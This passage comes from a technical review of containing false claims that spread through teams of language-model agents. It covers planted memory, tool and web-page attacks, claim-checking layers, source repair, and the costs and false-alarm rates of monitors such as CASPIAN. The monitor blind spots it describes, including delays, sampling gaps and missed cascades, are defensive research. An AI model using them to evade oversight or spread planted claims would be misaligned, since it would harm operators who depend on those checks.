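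Investigators therefore have to test combinations when single corrections fail. Nine agents form 36 pairs, and each pair needs repeated runs, so it helps to narrow the choice first. Investigators can do this by using lineage to see which agents supplied the figure to the one that cancelled the contract.

A hidden substitute causes a similar problem. Suppose only one research agent reported the wrong figure, but the purchasing team would have looked up the page itself if no report had arrived, and would have misread it too. A replay without the report still ends in a cancellation, even though the report caused the actual one. An operator needs the lineage to identify the agent that spread the claim, and the replay to learn that removing this agent wouldn't have prevented the damage, so the page or the model needs attention as well.

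Replay could also test bridges and amplifiers, which failure attribution leaves out, if the investigator measured the number of carriers instead of success or failure. In the castings example, seven agents carry the claim, but only one would without the planner's message, and three would without the report writer's briefing. Ranking agents by how many carriers are prevented when their message is removed would put the planner above the report writer simply because the planner acted earlier. To isolate the report writer's contribution as an amplifier, the investigator could replay the run with the briefing sent to one colleague instead of six and count how many fewer agents carry the claim.

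### Finding the first failure among reinforcement-learning agents

A related problem arises with reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error for a reward. These agents control things like simulated robots and don't exchange text, so a judge has no transcript to read. *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shefin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage method for finding "Patient-0", the first agent to fail.

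The first stage measures how stable each agent's behaviour is by making a tiny change to what the agent observes and calculating how much this affects its commitment to its chosen action. It then compares the true change with a straight-line prediction. For example, if the measure of commitment were 3x² and x rose from 1 to 1.1, the straight line would predict 3.60 and the true value would be 3.63, a difference of 0.03. With 30x², the difference would be 0.30, a sign that small changes can have a large effect on the agent's behaviour. The first agent whose difference goes far beyond its normal range becomes the suspect.

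But that agent may just be the most sensitive one. A small fault in one agent can grow as it spreads, so another agent crosses the alarm threshold first. The second stage therefore searches upstream. It uses the critic, a function learned in training that estimates how good a combination of actions is for each agent. From the critic's slope g and curvature H, it calculates

D = gᵀHg

for each pair of agents. If D is positive, the second agent amplifies deviations in the first agent's actions, and if it is negative, it dampens them. For each possible source, the method adds up how far that agent strayed from its normal behaviour during the turns in which D was positive. It moves to the agent with the highest total and repeats the search from there until no remaining agent has a notable total.

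Shefin and colleagues report that the method identified the first failing agent in 88.2% to 99.4% of cases. They tested it on 500 episodes of a simple coordination game with three or five agents and 100 episodes of the strategy game StarCraft II. They assume each episode has only one original failure.

The printed sum uses only the sign of D, so it ignores how strongly one agent affects another. A very unstable agent with almost no influence on the suspect could receive the highest total. The search might also go past the true origin if the threshold for a notable total is too low.

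Teams of language models have no critic of this kind, and operators who use a model through a provider can't calculate its slopes. The upstream search is easier to adapt to these teams, with lineage replacing the critic. In the castings case, a monitor would probably first flag the agent that cancelled the backup supplier, because a cancellation is easier to spot than a number in a memory entry. An investigator could then follow the figure back through the briefing and the planner's note to the research agent's entry, comparing each with its source.

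## Deciding which agents to isolate and what to undo

Once an operator knows where a false claim started and which agents carry it, they have to decide what to do with each agent. The options range from correcting one memory entry to stopping the whole team. The right choice depends on how fast the claim is spreading, which agents have already adopted it, and how certain the operator is of having identified the right agents.

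### A response for each role

At the origin, the operator should correct the source of the claim. Shutting down the research agent in the castings example would achieve little, because its memory entry would still contain 40,000 and the planner could read it again. The operator has to correct that entry and the copy that a colleague wrote in turn 4. If an attacker planted the number on the supplier's web page, the operator also has to block the page, or the next agent that reads it will become another origin.

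When an agent is a bridge, the operator should cut a route. If the operator holds back the planner's messages to the purchasing team, the planner can keep working with its own team and the figure stays within that team. This works only until the report writer reads the note in turn 3, because after that the purchasing team can spread the figure without the planner.

The aim with an amplifier is to limit its reach. The report writer could first send its briefing to one colleague, who checks the figure before the other five receive it. If the briefing has already gone out, the log shows which six colleagues need a correction.

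None of these steps reverses what the agents have done outside the network, such as cancelling the backup supplier. It therefore makes sense to hold cancellations, payments and other irreversible actions as soon as the alarm goes off, and work out each agent's role afterwards.

### When a small error grows

How urgently the operator has to act depends on whether the claim is growing or fading. The spread model by Xie and colleagues weighs each carrier's chance per round of converting a reader, the transmission rate β, against a correction rate δ, the chance per round that a carrier drops the claim. If sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i carries the claim in round t, then

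sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Πⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

where the product runs over all agents whose output agent i reads. The first term covers carriers that keep the claim, and the second covers new converts.

While there are few carriers, the claim tends to grow if

β × ρ > δ

Here ρ is the network's spectral radius, the factor by which the number of routes grows with each additional step. Suppose a coordinator exchanges messages with four workers. It can send a claim to any of the four, and each can send it back only to the coordinator, so the number of routes quadruples every two steps. That is an average doubling per step, so ρ is 2. If β is 0.3 and δ is 0.2, then βρ is 0.6, which exceeds δ, and the expected number of carriers soon grows by a factor of 1 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.4 per round. If better checking raises δ to 0.7, the factor falls to 0.9 and the claim dies out. But if all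 five agents read each other's output, ρ is 4 and βρ is 1.2, so even a δ of 0.7 isn't enough to stop the claim.

An operator can therefore slow a cascade by screening messages (which lowers β), correcting carriers (which raises δ), or cutting links (which can lower ρ).

The condition is misleading for a one-way chain, in which each agent reads only the output of the agent before it. Every route ends at the last agent, so ρ is 0 and the condition never holds, but the error reached 92% coverage in the researchers' five-agent chain. They estimated δ at 0.005, so a carrier would still have a 50% chance of holding the claim after 138 rounds. The condition correctly implies that the claim will eventually fade, but the run ends long before that.

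The model is also less accurate for realistic attacks. When Xie and colleagues first fitted it to the spread of a random codeword, the typical error in coverage was about 3 to 7 percentage points, compared with about 17 points for attacks with real content. In every network with a feedback loop, the fitted transmission was above the threshold, so these fits include no case where the condition correctly predicted that a claim would die out. The researchers describe the risk measure based on it as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor.

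### Where the error enters

Xie and colleagues planted the same error at different agents in CrewAI and LangGraph, two frameworks with a central coordinator. The infection rate was 100% in both frameworks when the coordinator received the error, but only 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph when a worker received it.

These figures probably overstate how well a coordinator filters its workers' errors. The teams had four agents, so if the infection rate is the share of agents that carry the error, one infected worker is enough for a rate of 25%. Rates below 25% suggest that in many runs the worker never stated the error, perhaps because the coordinator gave it nothing to do. The experiment still supports checking the coordinator's output first, since an error there reached every agent.

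### Checking claims before other agents read them

The same researchers built a layer between the agents that checks each message before delivering it. The layer leaves the connections between agents unchanged and works in five steps.

1. **Split.** A language model divides the message into single claims. "The supplier can make 40,000 castings, so we can drop the backup" becomes a claim about capacity and a claim about the backup.
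2. **Trace.** The layer looks for related claims in a lineage graph, which records each claim's source and time and which other claims support or contradict it. The graph separates confirmed claims from unverified ones.
3. **Screen.** A small model compares the new claim with the confirmed ones. It marks the claim green if it follows from them, red if it contradicts them, and yellow if neither is true. The misread capacity would be yellow, because nothing in the graph mentions the supplier yet.
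4. **Verify.** The layer can look for outside evidence on yellow claims and have a language model judge it. Strict mode checks all yellow claims, and Balanced mode checks only those from influential agents such as coordinators and summarisers. Speed mode checks none and attaches a warning instead.
5. **Roll back.** If a message contains a red claim, the layer returns it to its author with the conflicting evidence and asks for a new version. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it removes the red claims and delivers the rest.

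"Rollback" here means rewriting a message before anyone reads it. It doesn't restore an agent's memory or reverse an action.

An early mistake can cause the layer to block true claims later. Suppose it wrongly confirms that the supplier can make 40,000 castings. If another agent then reads the supplier's page and reports 4,000, the layer blocks the correction because it contradicts a confirmed claim. In a test of the screening model, 20% of the claims it marked green did not follow from the evidence, although the published percentages are consistent with a sample of only five green claims. A larger version of the model made no such mistakes on that sample.

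### How well the claim layer worked

The researchers tested the layer in MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph. They planted one false claim per run, framed as a plain statement, company policy or an urgent security fix. The table shows averages over the nine combinations of framework and framing, with 120 runs for each. "Self-review" means agents check their own messages. AGrail is a message filter, and CFG restricts which agent may act after which.

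| Method | Final result free of the claim | Free of the claim and usable | Free of the claim, worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 0.8% |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 58.3% |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 76.7% |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 76.7% |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 36.7% |
| CFG | 76% | 16% | 40.0% |

The May 2026 version of the paper claims that the layer protects at least 89% of runs in every mode, but that figure is the weakest mode's average across settings. In LangGraph, Speed mode protected only 58.3% of runs when the claim looked like company policy. The average also includes plain statements, which agents usually ignored even without a defence. Excluding them lowers Speed mode's average to 85.8%.

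The effects are still large, since the disguised claims succeeded in most undefended runs. But Xie and colleagues built the verification step's knowledge base themselves, so an operator whose sources don't cover the supplier's capacity should expect worse results.

Removing parts of the layer showed that detection alone barely helped. When the layer screened and verified claims but didn't block or return messages, 3.1% of runs ended free of the error, compared with 2.2% without any defence. The share was 14.4% when the layer could block messages but no longer screened or verified claims, and 40.0%, with large variation between runs, when it treated each message as a whole instead of splitting it.

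The layer also seems to slow the spread more than it reverses it. In AutoGen, Speed mode reduced the estimated β from 0.26 to 0.05 and the final coverage from 76% to 17%. The researchers aimed to increase the correction rate too, but the estimate fell from 0.10 to 0. This rate is hard to estimate with so few carriers. The network's spectral radius ρ was 3, so β × ρ was still 0.15, above the estimated correction rate. Under the researchers' model, the claim would therefore have kept spreading in a longer run.

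### Treating agents that nobody attacked

A layer that checks messages doesn't repair agents that already hold the claim. In *INFA-GUARD*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether treating only the attackers is enough. They let the attackers spread harmful content for one round, then either did nothing, treated only the attackers, or treated both the attackers and the agents they had infected.

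When the researchers treated only the attackers, the share of agents behaving harmfully or incorrectly after three rounds was higher than when they also treated the infected agents, by 11% in attacks through memory and 30% in attacks through tools. With only the attackers treated, the share also kept rising between the first and third rounds, by 7% for memory attacks and 5% for tool attacks. The researchers don't specify whether these figures are percentages or percentage points, but either way, the infected agents could spread the content without the attackers.

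Zhou and colleagues call an agent infected only if it gave an acceptable answer at first but a harmful or wrong one later. This definition suits teams in which all agents answer the same question. It doesn't fit the planner in the castings case, which had given no answer about the supplier's capacity before it read a wrong one.

INFA-Guard represents each agent by its latest message, how that message differs from the previous one, and the average of its messages so far. A neural network combines this with the same information about messages between agents, then estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected. INFA-Guard uses different parts of the network for early and late rounds because an infection looks different as it develops.

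INFA-Guard then checks whether the labels are consistent. An infected agent should have at least one neighbour that is an attacker or infected. If it has none, the system relabels it as harmless, provided it is more than two steps from any known attacker and its infection probability has not clearly risen. Otherwise, the system labels the agent's most suspicious neighbour as an attacker or as infected.

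To measure the rise, the system gives the latest estimate a weight of 0.3 and the previous smoothed value a weight of 0.7. If the smoothed value was 0.20 and the latest estimate is 0.60, the new smoothed value is 0.32. This rise of 0.12 is above the threshold of 0.05, so the system looks for the cause among the agent's neighbours. It can blame a neighbour wrongly, because the agent may have changed its answer on its own or after reading a poisoned web page.

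INFA-Guard replaces each agent it labels an attacker with a copy of the agent least likely to be one, including that agent's role, memory and tools. It keeps the agents it labels infected but has a language model rewrite their replies, in the hope that correct information will undo the infection in later rounds.

| Attack on agents running GPT-4o-mini | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
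| Misleading instructions, common-sense questions | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
| Misleading instructions, maths problems | 18.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Tools | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| Memory | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |

The table shows the share of agents behaving harmfully or incorrectly after three rounds, in networks with random connections. The system also worked in larger teams without retraining. In teams of 50 agents, 9.2% behaved this way after three rounds, compared with 17.3% without a defence.

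Part of the improvement may come from the model that rewrites the replies. It is instructed to give the correct answer, and in these tests it was GPT-4o, which is stronger than the GPT-4o-mini that the agents used. INFA-Guard also performed well when the agents ran on the much larger Qwen3-235B, so the rewriting model's strength probably doesn't account for all of the improvement.

Replacing an agent with a copy of a healthy one also works poorly in teams with specialised jobs. If INFA-Guard replaced the planner with a copy of the report writer, the manufacturer would have two report writers and no planner. Rewriting a reply keeps every agent in its role, but Zhou and colleagues don't describe removing the false claim from an infected agent's memory.

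### Searching outward and repairing the source

*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a search for the source with a replay of everything that followed. Its graph has a separate point for each agent in each round, so eight agents in three rounds give 24 points. Time links connect an agent's state in one round to its state in the next, and message links connect a sender to an agent that used its message in the next round.

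PropGuard works in four steps.

1. A neural network reads only the agents' responses and gives each point a risk score. The three highest-scoring points become the starting points of the search.
2. A small language model, the inspector, examines the surroundings of each starting point, now including received messages, memory and tool outputs. It adds one connected point at a time to the suspicious set, or stops. The researchers trained it on simulated attacks, with a reward for matching the truly compromised points and a small penalty for each point it added.
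3. Another model decides which suspicious points are harmful, and whether the problem came from a message, a tool, memory or the agent itself. Harmful points with no harmful point before them become the sources.
4. PropGuard repairs each source, for example by deleting a poisoned memory entry, and has it answer again. It then replays all later states that the source could have influenced, in order.

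The inspector is instructed to treat missing a compromised agent as worse than including a harmless one. A published example shows the effect of this instruction. Eight agents discussed whether light fixtures are a fixed asset, and three had poisoned memories that led them to answer no. By the third round, the majority had switched from the correct answer, yes, to no. The inspector identified three agents as starting points, but all three were honest, and two were still giving the right answer.

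The inspector nevertheless reached all three attackers, but by then it had marked 20 of the 24 points as suspicious. The next step cleared four, leaving 16. Agents had answered no at 13 points in the whole run, so at least three of those 16 were correct answers. PropGuard named the three attackers and one honest agent as sources. After the repair and replay, all eight agents gave the correct answer.

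Including the honest agent among the suspects did little harm because PropGuard only asked it to answer again. If PropGuard had removed every suspect, the team would have lost a useful member. Erring toward false accusations is therefore reasonable only if the response to an accusation is mild.

Yan and colleagues also measured how much the choice of response matters by keeping the search the same but cutting off the suspected agents instead of repairing the sources. For networks with random connections, the table shows the share of tasks in which most agents ended with a correct or safe answer.

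| Attack | No defence | Cutting off suspects | Repair and replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading instructions | 55.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Tools | 51.7% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Memory | 53.3% | 85.0% | 93.3% |

If each attack was tested on 60 tasks, which is consistent with the percentages, repair saved 15 more of the 180 tasks than cutting agents off did. This supports correcting agents where possible, although the tasks were questions that agents could answer again. PropGuard started repair after three complete rounds, which may be too late for actions that can't be undone.

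The same researchers tested INFA-Guard and got weaker results than its developers. With agents running on the same model in randomly connected networks, 17.7% of agents were still compromised after tool attacks and 12.3% after memory attacks, compared with 2.1% and 6.1% in the original tests. Undefended agents were less vulnerable to tool attacks in the new tests (48.3% against 67.5%), so stronger attacks can't explain the gap in the tool-attack results. Defence results from one research group may not carry over to another group's setup.

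### Do role names improve containment?

The claim layer's Balanced mode, which concentrates its checks on influential agents, is the closest test of acting on the amplifier. In LangGraph, when the false claim looked like company policy, Balanced mode protected 85.8% of runs, compared with 58.3% for Speed mode and 85.0% for Strict mode. Checking the influential agents therefore protected about as many runs as checking everyone. But Balanced mode used about as many tokens there as Strict mode, so it wasn't very selective, probably because nearly all information passed through the coordinator.

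Zhou and colleagues found that treating attackers isn't enough once they have infected other agents, and Yan and colleagues found that repairing sources works better than cutting off suspects. Neither result shows that finding the right source mattered, because a replay with several freshly generated answers might also help if it started from the wrong agents. None of the three studies tests whether identifying a bridge helps.

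A direct test would keep the alarm, the response and the number of treated agents the same in every run, but choose the agents by role in some runs and at random from all carriers in others. None of the three studies makes this comparison. Their results justify using role names to decide which agents to examine first, but not yet to isolate agents automatically.

### Weighing a wrong isolation against a late one

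A defence can look successful because it stops the agents' work. In AutoGen, when the false claim looked like company policy, AGrail kept 89.2% of final results free of it, but Xie and colleagues found no run whose result was both usable and free of the claim. Mistakenly isolating a coordinator can also stop the work, because its workers receive no further instructions.

Suppose p is the probability that the suspected agent is really spreading the claim, C is the cost of isolating it by mistake, and H is the harm from leaving it active if the suspicion is right. Isolation is worthwhile if

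p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H)

If a short pause loses 8 hours of work and a missed spreader causes 40 hours of repairs, the operator should pause the agent whenever p, the probability that it is a spreader, is above 8/48, or 17%. If removing the agent would lose 64 hours of work, the operator should remove it only when p is above 64/104, or 62%.

The probability that an agent has been correctly identified as the amplifier must account for false alarms as well as misidentification. CASPIAN ranked the correct amplifier first in roughly 70% to 80% of cascades. If only half of its alarms were real, the agent it ranked first would be an amplifier less than 40% of the time. In this example, that probability is high enough to justify pausing the agent but not removing it.

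Waiting for more certainty also gives errors more time to spread. When Xie and colleagues corrected an error at step 2, 4 or 6 of a run, the agents had already produced an average of 1.0, 2.9 or 3.9 rounds of polluted context. These numbers indicate how much material someone has to clean up. They almost have to rise with the delay, because they count the errors made before the correction, and they don't show that late corrections fail more often. In the earlier example with a growth factor of 1.4 per round, waiting two rounds would roughly double the number of carriers.

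Briefly holding a suspected coordinator's outgoing messages is often a good compromise. During the hold, the operator can check the spreading claim against its original source, and the coordinator keeps its memory so it can resume if the suspicion was wrong. If the claim is false, the operator has to search shared memory for everything the agents wrote after the claim first appeared, because an entry such as "40,000, confirmed" can restart the cascade even after every agent has corrected its answer.

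## Working out what monitoring costs

A monitor slows every turn and uses computing power, and sometimes tokens, even in the many runs where nothing goes wrong. The operator has to store and protect the logs, and people have to review false alarms. A cascade also keeps spreading until the monitor confirms it. Most published figures cover only the delay per turn and the tokens, but false alarms and late confirmation can easily outweigh both.

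### Delay per turn

Venkatesh and colleagues measured how much time CASPIAN adds to an average turn, with agents running on GPT-5.4 and an Nvidia A100 graphics processor.

| Runs | Turn without CASPIAN | Time added | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMAS, harmless | 12.8 s | 84 ms | 0.66% |
| TAMAS, failed attacks | 15.1 s | 109 ms | 0.72% |
| TAMAS, successful attacks | 18.6 s | 173 ms | 0.93% |
| ACIArena, harmless | 21.4 s | 201 ms | 0.94% |
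| ACIArena, failed attacks | 24.2 s | 216 ms | 0.89% |
| ACIArena, successful attacks | 29.8 s | 287 ms | 0.96% |

The percentages are low mainly because the turns are slow. If a turn took one second, adding 84 milliseconds would lengthen it by 8.4%, and adding 287 milliseconds would lengthen it by 28.7%. Switching to a faster model could therefore raise the relative overhead tenfold without any change to the monitor.

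The time CASPIAN adds also depends on the traffic. It adds 2.4 times as much to harmless turns in ACIArena as in TAMAS, though those turns last only 1.7 times as long. It adds the most during successful attacks, when a quick alarm matters most, and the researchers attribute the longer delay to longer chains of propagation and denser interaction.

An operator can avoid most of the delay by letting the next turn begin while CASPIAN is still analysing the last one. But an agent could then do something irreversible, such as cancel a contract, before the analysis finishes, so irreversible actions should still wait for the result.

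### Growth with the number of agents

CASPIAN makes one influence estimate per channel for each directed pair of agents. Six agents form 30 directed pairs, which gives 120 estimates over four channels. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages during a real incident in July 2026. If 1,200 agents can all influence each other, they form 1,438,800 directed pairs, which gives 5,755,200 estimates, about 48,000 times as many as for six agents.

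The number of operations needed to fully decompose the influence matrix grows with the cube of the number of agents. Going from 6 agents to 1,200 multiplies that cube by 8 million, from 216 to about 1.7 billion. Even if the decomposition takes ten or twenty times that many operations, a modern processor needs at most a few seconds. CASPIAN also uses only the two largest singular values, which standard methods can find without a full decomposition.

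Memory could be a tighter limit. For each estimate, CASPIAN keeps a table of covariances for the source, target and history vectors. If each vector had 100 numbers, the table would have 300 × 300 entries and take up 360 kilobytes. Together, the tables would take up 43 megabytes for six agents and about 2 terabytes for 1,200. Venkatesh and colleagues write that the computation needed to update an estimate grows in proportion to the length of these vectors, but the size of the table grows with the square of that length.

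An operator could reduce the number of estimates in several ways:

| Approach for 1,200 agents | Estimates per turn | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5,755,200 | Cost |
| Sparse links, each agent sending to 10 others | 48,000 | Doesn't help if all agents read one message board |
| Sampling 120 agents | 57,120 | Misses most paths |
| 40 groups of 30, with one combined arrow each way between any two groups | 145,440 | Names only the group when a claim crosses between groups |

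Skipping pairs of agents that have no possible connection saves the most work with the least risk, and CASPIAN already does this. Sampling agents is much riskier. A random tenth of the agents includes the origin, the bridge and the amplifier of a cascade, all three, in only about 1 in 1,000 cascades. The operator could also sample turns. Analysing every fifth turn saves 80% of the work but can delay an alarm by up to four turns.

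Venkatesh and colleagues tested none of these shortcuts, and they call the computation needed for the decomposition negligible only for small to moderate teams. It is unknown whether their alarm rule would still work with the shortcuts, because leaving out or merging agents changes the singular values the rule depends on.

### Methods that call a language model

CASPIAN makes no extra calls to a language model, whereas a judge needs at least one. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives a formula for the cost of such a monitor, which in simplified notation is

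cost = a × R + b × n × W

Here R is the number of tokens the monitor reads over all its calls, and W is the number it writes if it answers once per call. Each token costs a to read and b to write, and the monitor averages n answers for each score. When n is five, a monitor that writes long explanations can cost more for writing than for reading.

How much the judge reads depends on how far back it looks. The table assumes 200-token messages and a judge that runs after each one. It leaves out the judge's instructions.

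| What the judge reads each time | Run of 60 messages | Run of 120 messages |
|---|---|---|
| The new message | 12,000 tokens | 24,000 tokens |
| The last ten messages | 111,000 tokens | 231,000 tokens |
| Everything so far | 366,000 tokens | 1,452,000 tokens |

Doubling the length of the run roughly doubles the first two costs but quadruples the third. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes the same quadratic growth for agents that receive the full conversation history every turn. In a team of such agents, a judge that also rereads everything after each message roughly doubles the number of tokens read. The paper's alternative for agents is a short record of each step. A judge could use these records too, but they might leave out the figure that was wrong.

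A judge's instructions can use more tokens than the messages it checks. *Signals and Queries* (2026) describes a system that checks which of 36 policies apply to a conversation. Asking a judge about each policy takes 36 calls and about 69,000 tokens per turn. The paper's alternative needs one embedding of the new text and 37 microseconds of ordinary computation for all 36 policies. It is less precise than the judge, so the paper suggests using it as a first filter and sending only the remaining cases to a judge.

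Most published measurements of judges come from related tasks. *MCAIR* (2026) used judges to detect unfaithful behaviour by agents. With GPT-4o-mini, the judge used an average of 1,160 tokens when given only the final answer and 4,960 when given the complete record. Each call took about 1 to 3 seconds. The paper's detector, a small classifier that runs on the model's internal activations, took 0.12 to 0.18 milliseconds, excluding the time needed to capture the activations. Operators who use a model through a provider usually can't capture them.

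Smaller models don't save time in proportion to their size. *TRACE* (2026), which evaluates written reasoning, compares a judge with 7 billion parameters to a specialised system with 184 million. The system is 38 times smaller but only about twice as fast, taking about 2 seconds per sample on an A100 compared with the judge's 4.

Reading selectively helps more. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) introduces AgentAuditor, which examines only the points where agents' reasoning diverges. It used 973 tokens per sample, 45% fewer than the 1,762 used by an LLM judge. But it wrote more tokens than the judge did, so if written tokens cost five times as much as read ones, it saves only 31% in money. The method can also miss cascades, because agents that have all adopted the same false claim no longer diverge.

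| Method | Published cost | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| CASPIAN | 84–287 ms per turn, no extra model calls | Small teams, GPT-5.4, A100 |
| Judge, final answer only | 1,160 tokens per run | GPT-4o-mini, after the run |
| Judge, complete record | 4,960 or 5,540 tokens per run | GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3.2, after the run |
| Judge checking 36 policies | About 69,000 tokens per turn | One call per policy, conversation of median length |
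| Judge of 7 billion parameters | About 4 s per sample | Own A100, about 16 GB of memory |
| AgentAuditor | 973 tokens per sample | Compares agents' solutions to a task |
| Claim layer, Speed | 21,227 tokens and 150 s per run | Safe runs only, includes the agents' own work |
| Claim layer, Balanced | 30,844 tokens and 180 s per run | Same |
| Claim layer, Strict | 57,610 tokens and 218 s per run | Same |
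| PropGuard | No running cost in figures; about 10 hours of training | Eight H100 processors for training |
| BLADE | About $0.0015 per failed run | Estimate from the model's list price |

These figures can't be ranked directly, because some cover a turn, some a whole run, and some include the agents' own work.

### What the claim layer, PropGuard and BLADE spend

Xie and colleagues report 7,365 tokens and 41 seconds for runs without any defence. These figures come from a separate experiment and cover all runs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that even Speed mode about triples token use and running time. Strict mode uses nearly twice as many tokens as Balanced mode and raises the share of safe, usable results only from 91% to 93%.

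Averaging token use over safe runs alone can make a weak defence look efficient. The message filter AGrail averages 19,902 tokens per safe run, slightly fewer than Speed mode, but only 11% of its runs ended with a safe and usable result, compared with 88% for Speed. If failed runs use as many tokens as safe ones, AGrail uses about 181,000 tokens for each safe result and Speed about 24,000. On the same basis, self-review rises from 12,749 tokens to about 40,000.

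That calculation applies only to attacked runs, because the researchers planted a false claim in every run. If Speed mode adds 14,000 tokens to each run and 1% of runs are attacked, the operator protects 100 runs for each one that is attacked, which uses 1.4 million extra tokens.

Yan and colleagues describe PropGuard's running time as moderate and show it only in a chart. In their example with eight agents, the search started from three responses and eventually marked 20 of 24 as suspicious. This took the inspector at least 17 further steps, and a second model then diagnosed each of the 20 responses separately. The repair and replay required additional work. Checking a short discussion can therefore take more model calls than the discussion itself.

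Failure attribution is cheap by comparison because it only has to run after a failure. Guo and colleagues estimate that BLADE cost about $1.90 for 1,228 failed runs, partly because it checks at most two sources for each step. In a run of 156 steps, that is at most 309 handoffs, whereas checking every pair would mean 12,090. In their experiments, BLADE checked 13% to 23% as many handoffs as an exhaustive search and was at least as accurate in three groups of runs. The cost was also low because the inputs were short. The model accepts only 32,000 tokens, so the researchers had to shorten longer runs.

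### Storage and privacy

None of these papers reports how much storage its logs need, but the main quantities are easy to estimate. A message of 200 tokens takes up about 800 bytes. An embedding of 1,000 numbers takes up 4,000 bytes, five times as much as the text. CASPIAN turns a broadcast into a separate event for each recipient. If one agent writes to 1,199 others and the log stores the embedding with each event, the copies take up about 4.8 megabytes. Storing the content once with a list of recipients avoids this.

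At eight bytes per estimate, CASPIAN's stored influence matrices take up about 1 kilobyte per turn for six agents and 46 megabytes per turn for 1,200 fully connected agents. The operator could delete matrices from before the onset, since the role formulas don't use them.

Deleting the text soon after computing the influence estimates protects privacy best. But then nobody can check whether the claim that spread was false, and investigators can't trace it back to the supplier's page. A compromise is to keep full logs for a few days, and longer only for runs that raised an alarm. False alarms then reduce privacy too, because each one lets a reviewer read the complete record of a harmless run.

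### How many alarms are real

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 tasks and attackers target 1% of them. In its comparison with other detectors in AutoGen, CASPIAN caught 86.8% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. Those rates give the following result:

| | Runs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 100 | 87 |
| Harmless | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 582 |

Only 15% of the alarms are real. If each review takes 15 minutes, the operator spends about 146 hours reviewing all the alarms, or 1.7 hours for each attack found. The share of alarms that are real rises to 66% if attackers target 10% of runs and falls below 2% if they target 0.1%.

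The false-alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on 169 harmless runs per framework. Eight false alarms in 169 runs are compatible with a true rate between about 2.4% and 9.1%, which would mean between 240 and 900 false alarms in the example. The rate was also calculated from a score for the whole run, and the online alarm may go off more often.

A second check can remove many false alarms. In the same comparison, a judge that read the complete record caught 71.3% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. If this judge checked only the 582 runs that CASPIAN flagged, and the two methods' errors were independent, 62 real and 25 false alarms would remain. About 71% of the alarms would be real, but the operator would miss 38 of the 100 attacks. In practice, both methods may wrongly flag the same unusual but harmless runs, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

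At about 5,000 tokens per record, judging the 582 flagged runs would take 2.9 million tokens, compared with 50 million for all 10,000. The operator would get this large reduction even when using the judge only to sort the alarms by urgency and dismissing none automatically.

### How far a cascade spreads before confirmation

In AutoGen on TAMAS, CASPIAN took an average of 1.45 turns after a cascade began to confirm it and identify the agents' roles. In LLM Debate on ACIArena, it took 2.71 turns. At the average turn lengths during successful attacks, these delays are roughly 27 to 81 seconds, more than 100 times as long as the time CASPIAN adds to a turn.

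The spread model and transmission rates of Xie and colleagues give a rough idea of what happens in that time. By fitting the model, they estimated that a carrier's chance of converting a reader in one round was 0.92 in a chain, 0.67 in a team with a central coordinator and 0.37 in a team where agents read each other's output. The table applies these rates to teams of five agents and omits the small correction rates. The error starts with the first agent in the chain, with the coordinator, or with any agent in the third team.

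| Layout | Expected carriers after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Coordinator and four workers | 3.7 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Everyone reads everyone | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.8 |

In a chain, a delay of two turns still leaves about half the team unaffected, but with a coordinator, most workers have the error after one round. This fits what the researchers observed in LangGraph, where the error reached a large share of agents by the second message step, and in AutoGen and CAMEL, where it reached almost all of them within three. A message step can be shorter than one of CASPIAN's turns, so the error may spread even further before confirmation.

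CASPIAN's delay also starts only at the onset it detects, which can come after the first agent has adopted the claim. A confirmed alarm will therefore often come too late to stop the claim from spreading in teams with a coordinator or a group chat. It can still prevent the actions that follow, as long as the hold on irreversible actions begins at the onset.

### Measuring the overhead of one's own system

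An operator can measure these costs before relying on a monitor:

1. **Time the monitor's own code.** Comparing total running times with and without the monitor is usually hopeless. If turn times vary with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 seconds takes about 39,000 turns of each kind. It is much easier to record when the monitor starts and finishes, or to play recorded traffic through it. The operator should note the median and the slowest 5% of turns in milliseconds, and only then calculate percentages.
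2. **Count everything the monitor uses.** This includes model calls, tokens read and written, repeated answers, retries, memory and processor time. Logging needs a separate measurement, because the operator may want to keep it even without the monitor.
3. **Vary the size.** The same tasks with 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents show how costs grow. If doubling the team quadruples the cost, going from 40 agents to 1,200 will multiply it by 900.
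4. **Measure storage per run.** The test should include tasks with long web pages and files, since these can take up far more space than the messages. Multiplying by the number of runs and the retention period gives the total.
5. **Count false alarms from the actual online rule.** The harmless runs should include rushed, busy teamwork. If 300 representative runs produce no false alarm, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Multiplying the rate by the expected number of runs and the time per review gives the workload.
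6. **Plant harmless test errors.** In a copy of the system without access to real accounts, the operator can insert a wrong figure at different agents and record when the alarm goes off. The delay should run from the first wrong entry to the moment when somebody could act. The operator should also count how many agents carry the figure by then, and how many payments, orders or cancellations would already have gone out.

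## Tracing roles in large agent networks: cases from 2026

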